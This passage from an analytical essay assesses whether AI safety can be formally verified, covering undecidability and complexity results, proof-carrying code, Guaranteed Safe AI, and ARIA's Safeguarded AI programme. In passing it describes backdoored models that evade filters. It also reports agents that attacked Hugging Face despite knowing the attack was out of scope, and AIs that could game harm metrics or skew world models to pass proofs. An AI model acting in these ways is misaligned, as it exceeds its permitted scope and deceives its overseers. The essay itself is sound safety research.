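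He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list exactly those statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order statements combine "for all" and "there is" with "and", "or" and "not". To prove the theorem, we take any Turing machine M and write a statement that describes a complete run of M, with a grid of times and tape cells, the initial tape, a rule for each kind of step and a moment at which M halts. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if M halts. The negation of the statement is therefore true in every finite structure if and only if M runs for ever, and no algorithm can list exactly the machines that run for ever.

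Gumbau Mezquita accepts that for any one finite structure, an exhaustive search can decide whether a property holds, though this may take an infeasible amount of computation. This concession matters because developers know what hardware their system runs on. He replies that a self-modifying AI might later move to a different configuration. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem only rules out a method that works for all statements. A particular statement may still have a proof that covers every size, just as Turing's proof of his factorial routine covers every n from 1 up.

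### AI systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's main result concerns AI that rewrites its own program. He represents self-modification as a function Φ that turns the text of a program into the text of its next version. An update preserves a program's status if the old and new versions are both safe or both unsafe. He proves that for certain functions Φ, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status. This is another application of Rice's theorem, because if the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's, then "the update preserves the status" is a semantic property of the old version.

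His own example is a counterexample to his inference that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. In that example, "safe" means halting on every input, and Φ turns each program into one that runs forever on every input except possibly 0. The new version is never safe, so once we know that the current version is safe, we know that the update will make it unsafe. The question he proved undecidable is hard in this example only because it includes finding out whether the current version is safe.

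Another update rule Φ does support his conclusion. It treats the old version's output on input 0 as the text of a program M. On input n, the new version runs M for n steps, then outputs 0 if M is still running and loops forever if M has halted. The old version can be a program that prints M's text and stops on every input, which is obviously safe. The new version is safe if and only if M never halts, so no algorithm can predict whether it is safe for every M.

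But an AI system does not have to install every update it can generate. Suppose it keeps its current version until a proof checker has accepted a proof that the next one is safe, and suppose no update can change the checker. If the first version is safe, all later versions are safe too, by the same induction that extends an invariant to a whole run. The system will miss some good updates because it finds no proof for them. Gumbau Mezquita points out that it must also wait for each check to finish, because otherwise it would act for a time without an accepted safety proof.

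He grants that his theorem does not apply if developers restrict how a system can modify itself, but he maintains that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. A counterexample is an update that adds 1 to a program's numerical output, which changes what the program computes every time but never affects whether the program halts.

He also argues that using one AI to supervise another leads to an endless regress. A supervisor able to assess a general AI would have to be equally general, so it would need a supervisor of its own. But a supervisor that checks proofs does not have to be as general as the AI, since a small proof checker like Necula and Lee's works however sophisticated the program that found the proof. The regress is a more serious problem when a supervisor must judge an AI's behaviour without a proof, as when one language model grades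 another's answers.

### The worst input and the worst system

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, bases one argument on computational complexity, so it also applies to finite systems. Yao proves that deciding whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. In coNP problems, a "no" answer has a short proof that a machine can check quickly, in this case a single input on which the system acts unsafely. To prove hardness, Yao turns a logical formula with true-or-false variables into a system that takes their values as input. The system acts safely if the formula is true for these values and unsafely otherwise. It is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem.

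Yao then argues that tolerating a small error rate does not help. If the formula is not always true, it is false for at least one of the 2^m possible inputs, so the hardness proof also works for any tolerated error rate below 1 in 2^m. Yao expects society to demand a rate of about one in a billion for high-stakes AI, and claims that verification at this rate is hard for any sufficiently complex system.

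The proof applies only to error tolerances below 1 in 2^m, where m is the number of binary input variables, so it covers a smaller range of tolerances as the system grows. It covers a tolerance of one in a billion only up to m = 29. A system with 29 variables has about 537 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all. For larger systems, three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, provided that the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the tests.

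Yao has a good answer to this reliance on averages. A capable AI that pursues the wrong goal searches for the rare situations in which its constraints fail, rather than meeting situations at random. This is a strong reason to demand a proof that covers every input, but it doesn't show that such a proof is hard to find. Hardness theorems are about the hardest systems to verify, such as one built to encode a difficult formula. A safety proof has to cover every input to only one system, which may be much easier to verify.

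The same distinction applies to Großmann (2026). *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes results by Agarwal and Yao, among others, as "general worst-case results" that do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Großmann still concludes that alignment is not solvable in general, and defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a general guarantee must also hold in rare or difficult cases. A guarantee for one system must cover the rare or difficult inputs it may receive, but its developers do not need a method that works for every other system.

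The worst-case system matters if someone builds it on purpose. Yao describes a system whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret key, which makes detecting that behaviour as hard as breaking the encryption. Großmann cites Sarah Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A sound verifier can only refuse to approve such systems.

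### Agents that act in the open world

A sound verifier can always reject a program, but it is of little use if it rejects almost every program. I find the case for pessimism most convincing when it is based on how many programs a verifier would have to reject, especially among agents that write and run code, modify themselves and act in the open world.

An agent might maintain a company's database by writing and running arbitrary programs. Confinement can guarantee that these programs never touch anything except the database, but they must be able to change the database to be useful. The company might require that no program delete a record it still needs. A verifier can easily enforce this by approving only programs that contain no delete instruction, but then the agent can never remove outdated records. If the verifier allows deletion, it has to determine which records a program will delete,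 which is undecidable in general. It also needs a precise definition of "still needs", which the company may be unable to provide.

Updates are a further difficulty because retraining a neural network may change all its weights, so a proof about the old version may not apply to the new one. One small change to seL4's code took about a year of proof work, even though its developers understood every line. Current tools cannot verify large language models, so a model that could install only updates proven safe would be unable to install any at present.

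In the open world, the safety of an action may also depend on facts nobody knows yet. Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise how a protein binds to its target. The work seems harmless, but the knowledge it produces would become dangerous if a new pathogen later turned out to rely on a similar interaction. Analysing the AI's program could not have revealed this. Rare failures also add up, and Yao calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions per second, with a failure rate of one in a billion, would fail about every 11.6 days.

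Großmann also cites an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. A sandbox that reliably blocked access to outside systems would have prevented the attack without anyone having to predict what the agents would do. But a proof of confinement holds only if its assumptions about the sandbox are true, and capable agents may find cases in which they are false.

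Little of the difficulty of verifying AI alignment depends on Rice's theorem. Even if an algorithm could decide every question about programs, checking that a program is harmless would still require a definition of harm and an accurate model of the world. The theorem does imply that no verifier can approve every harmless program and reject every harmful one, but it does not determine how many useful programs a verifier must reject. That depends partly on who writes them. Existing code rarely comes with a proof, whereas an AI agent can write programs in a form that is easy to verify and supply the proofs. This would reduce rejections, but only for properties that somebody can specify.

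## Proposals for AI systems built to be verifiable

Since no verifier can handle every AI system, developers can try to build systems that a verifier can handle. Language designers did the same when they restricted programs so that a compiler could check them. Some recent proposals restrict AI by filtering its outputs, and others by accepting an output only if it comes with a proof. Each makes some property provable, but people still have to define what counts as safe.

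### Machines that halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues that because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, developers should build models from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify finished ones. The paper assumes that someone has already written a judge function J(i, o), which takes an input i and the model's output o and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if J returns "true" for its output on every input.

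Melo and colleagues then consider only models that always halt, such as ordinary neural networks. If every input has L bits, a checker can run the model on all 2^L inputs and pass each output to the judge. This decides whether the model is aligned, but it quickly becomes impractical as L grows. They give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, yet 80 bits hold only ten characters of plain text. Checking that many inputs at a billion per second would take about 38 million years.

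Their more practical suggestion is to filter the outputs of a model M:

```
o := M(i)
if J(i, o) then output o
else output the default
```

The default is an output that the judge approves for this input. Every output of the combined system therefore passes the judge, even if nobody understands M. The model has to halt because the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. For example, if a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat returns 1.3, the filter replaces this value with a number between 0 and 1.

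The filter slows the system and sometimes replaces a useful answer. A chatbot can refuse to answer as a safe default, but a default may be harder to find for other systems. For example, a self-driving car cannot simply switch itself off on a motorway.

Melo and colleagues also propose combining proven parts through operations that preserve the desired property. This works well for halting, because two programs that always halt also halt when run one after the other. Other properties need more care. If two networks each return a number between 0 and 1, the average of their outputs also lies in that range, but the sum may not.

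### Agents that run in a loop

A single call to a language model halts because developers limit the number of tokens it can generate, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may run forever. A judge that assesses each output separately cannot detect whether a series of acceptable outputs is harmful as a whole.

Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving the agent a utility function from which a growing cost of time is subtracted:

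U(t, s) = R(s) − α × e^(βt)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, t is the time, and α and β are positive constants. If rewards are bounded, the penalty for time eventually exceeds every reward. The counter works whatever the model computes, but the penalty stops an agent only if the agent maximises U. The formula cannot guarantee halting by itself, because a trained model may not pursue the objective its developers chose, which is the problem Melo and colleagues set out to solve.

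They claim that once halting is decidable, other non-trivial properties are decidable too. As with programs in a total language, this is true in general only if the system's inputs and stored memory are also bounded. For an agent, the bound must cover everything it reads during a run. An agent that reads 1,000 bits at each of 100 steps has 2^100,000 possible input sequences.

### The judge inherits the problem

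The filter can be no more reliable than its judge, a program that must always halt. The judge can easily check that a number lies between 0 and 1. But if the AI writes programs, Rice's theorem applies, so a judge that never approves a harmful program must also reject some harmless ones.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice and leave it outside their argument. They compare their filter with Constitutional Classifiers, trained models that block potentially harmful outputs. If the judge is a trained classifier, the filter guarantees only that the classifier approved every output.

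Even a judge that understood an AI's outputs perfectly could not rule out harm from the outputs alone, because the text of an instruction may not reveal its effects. The judge would also need a description of the world in which the AI acts.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make that description a separate component. Their position paper, whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, defines a family of approaches with three parts:

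- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks each output instead of the system that produced it. It may be easier to build an understandable model of the AI's surroundings than to understand the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, where the rules are much simpler than a program that plays well.

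Ideally, the world model over-approximates what can happen, and it does not have to predict everything exactly. It can represent people by a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and the verifier must then show that the AI is safe for all of them. For example, the model for a self-driving car might let a pedestrian walk in any direction at up to a certain speed. Assuming a higher maximum walking speed makes the proof more trustworthy, but the car must then keep a greater distance. If the model allows too many behaviours, the verifier will reject every useful plan.

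The model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if it fails with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, this bound is 99.9% over a thousand steps but only 37% over a million. They therefore recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong, with a simpler backup system ready to take over. They also suggest approving an AI only for a limited time, which shortens the period that the proof must cover.

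"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" rates verifiers on a scale from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof that people can read and check. Strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's behaviour it has not covered. Ordinary tests, including automated attempts to provoke failures, rank lower.

Their example applications show how much depends on the specification. For translating C programs into Rust, the specification requires the two programs to be equivalent and the Rust version to be free of certain security flaws. For a medical assistant, it requires the AI to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments, which states the goal but gives a verifier nothing definite to check.

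### Programs and hardware that demand proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, propose in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that powerful computers should run only programs that carry proofs of safety. Their proposal extends Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code from packet filters to the most advanced AI. It would let an AI write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker.

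Tegmark and Omohundro propose enforcing the proof requirement in hardware. A graphics processor would not run a program without a valid proof, and a DNA synthesizer would not fill an order without one. Sensors that detected tampering would erase the device's secret keys. Tegmark and Omohundro also call for global standards, because a single unprotected factory could supply everyone else.

They expect that most of the deployed programs would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Developers would use networks to discover algorithms and then convert those algorithms into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a demonstration in which a network learned to add numbers, an automatic tool extracted a Python program from it, and the researchers used Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training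 data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Unlike addition, the skills of a language model may have no short, exact algorithm.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, but the claim follows more simply for a finite computer, because if it never enters a bad state, a list of all the states it can reach would prove this. Such a list may be far too long to write down, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe. If a flaw does exist, an attacker may also be unable to find it.

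They recommend starting with properties that are easier to specify than "don't drive humanity extinct". One such property is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. This would rule out many attacks, but not one in which an AI persuades an employee to reveal a password, because the password is valid.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple became the first director of a programme to develop these ideas at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives its budget as £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to use AI in safety-critical work, such as balancing an energy grid, with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

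ARIA has changed the plan considerably. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning because general-purpose models had improved so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. The agency put the money into tools for modelling and proof instead.

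ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical applications. It had hypothesised that companies might keep high-risk models from the public, and wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). *Safeguarded AI* adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

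So far, the programme has mainly produced groundwork for a guaranteed AI system. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which are intended to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes. Neither effort has yet produced a guaranteed AI system.

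The programme's main application is now cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to make more ambitious proofs feasible. A separate team attacks the results. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. Ammann notes that the verified seL4 kernel has already withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

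### What each restriction would prove

These proposals combine four kinds of restriction, which support different guarantees:

| Restriction | What people could prove | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on inputs, memory and steps | In principle, any true statement about the outputs | Most checks would take too long |
| A narrow property that every output must have | No output lacks the property | Whether outputs with the property can do harm |
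| A fixed set of possible actions | Nothing outside the set happens, whatever the AI computes | Harmful uses of the permitted actions |
| A check on whatever the AI produces | Each accepted product meets its specification | Anything the specification omits |

Limits on inputs and steps alone have so far let tools verify only small networks. The other restrictions suit large models better because the guarantees they provide do not depend on how the AI works internally.

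Checking what an AI produces also requires confining the AI. A proof about its official output does not limit the messages it can send or the programs it can run without going through the checker.

### Example: an AI that writes a controller

Suppose a company wants an AI to write the program that controls the inlet valve of a water tank. Engineers write the specification, which is that the tank contains between 20 and 80 litres at every reading. They also write the world model:

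- The tank starts with 50 litres, and the controller reads a sensor once a minute.
- The reading is wrong by at most 1 litre.
- An open valve adds 5 litres per minute, and a closed valve adds none.
- Users draw any amount from 0 to 3 litres per minute.

The AI submits a controller that opens the valve if the reading is below 50 and closes it otherwise. It also submits an invariant, which is that the tank contains between 46 and 56 litres at every reading. A proof checker then confirms the proof in four steps:

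1. The starting level of 50 litres satisfies the invariant.
2. If the valve opens, the true level was below 51. It rises by between 2 and 5 litres, so the next level is at least 48 and below 56.
3. If the valve closes, the true level was at least 49. It falls by at most 3 litres, so the next level is at least 46 and no higher than before.
4. Every level between 46 and 56 litres meets the specification.

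The company installs the controller only if the checker accepts the proof, even if the AI has already submitted many faulty proofs. For complicated physical systems, people may be unable to write a suitable invariant by hand. Ammann proposes training neural networks to serve as certificates, which play the same role as invariants and are much easier to check than to find.

The proof does not show that the world model is correct. If the valve sticks open and nobody draws water, a tank with 56 litres will contain more than 80 after five minutes. A monitor can often detect such faults. While the valve is supposed to be closed, the reading should never rise by more than 2 litres, the largest difference that sensor errors can cause. If it does, a backup can close a second valve, if that valve works.

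The specification may also be incomplete. A different controller could wear out the valve by opening and closing it too often, and still pass the check. The proof does not show that the AI is aligned, and the AI's next controller would need its own proof. The company also has to trust the proof checker, the compiler and the computer that runs the controller.

In this example, the engineers could write the world model themselves. To model an economy or a hospital, they would probably need an AI's help, and the AI could make the proof easy by leaving dangerous possibilities out of the model. Ammann expects that as machines take over the proofs, what people have to trust will increasingly be the specifications and assumptions, so part of ARIA's programme develops tools to help people examine those.

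### Can anyone model the physical world?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the proponents' side, names Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques. Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could use. He adds that even if they did, nobody could measure the state of the world precisely enough to prove much about the effects of an AI's actions.

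Biology is a hard case for these proposals. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to release biochemical designs only if they are provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares such demands to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers do not know what all human DNA does. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, pointing out that even a perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

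Proponents can settle for a narrower guarantee, such as a DNA machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. That guarantee requires comparing sequences rather than simulating a human body. The restriction is useful but does not protect against a new pathogen not on the list.

*On Controllability of AI* quotes another objection, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics may become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that today's theories are very reliable under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Our lack of knowledge about people and cells is a more serious problem than future revisions to physics.

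A reader of the proponents' reply asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model in which people can do anything would be sound, but the verifier would then have to block almost every message an AI sends, because it might provoke someone to violence. A narrower model would permit more messages, but its developers would have to justify every reaction they excluded.

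Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This does not show that the models a verifier needs are possible. The AI would need to predict only the results of one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every possible result of every permitted action. The AI's model may also be a neural network that nobody can examine.

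Their other reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, and regulators could then challenge them. But writing them down doesn't make them true, and a formal proof may lead people to trust them more than they should.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is a vague concept. If developers require that a chatbot never give harmful advice, whether it complies depends on many facts about the person who receives the advice. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

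A measurable substitute for harm can fail once an AI optimises for it. For example, if the specification measures harm by counting reported injuries, an AI could satisfy it by discouraging reports. The specification has to be more accurate the better the AI is at planning.

Proponents reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. This is only partly true, since human testers can recognise a harmful answer without being able to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest specifying the whole system instead of each component. For example, engineers can require that a car not hit pedestrians without specifying how it recognises them. AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two specifications conflict, though people would still have to choose between them.

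### Will rivals accept the cost?

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety. He argues that giving up generally capable AI in favour of such software would be uncompetitive, because a developer who waits for proofs will release less capable systems than one who does not.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect the loss to be small. They argue that neural networks are better at learning, but that ordinary code can run an algorithm just as efficiently once a network has discovered it. This assumes that someone can extract the algorithm, which has been done for addition but not for anything like a modern assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues add that much of the work is needed only once, because developers can reuse specifications and verification tools for later systems.

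Governments could also remove the competitive disadvantage by requiring guarantees. Tegmark proposes outlawing artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, and compares this to the rules for selling medicines. Such a law would have to bind developers in other countries too, and ARIA's experience suggests that international agreement is unlikely soon. A verified firewall does not depend on that agreement, because it protects its owner even if everyone else runs unverified AI.
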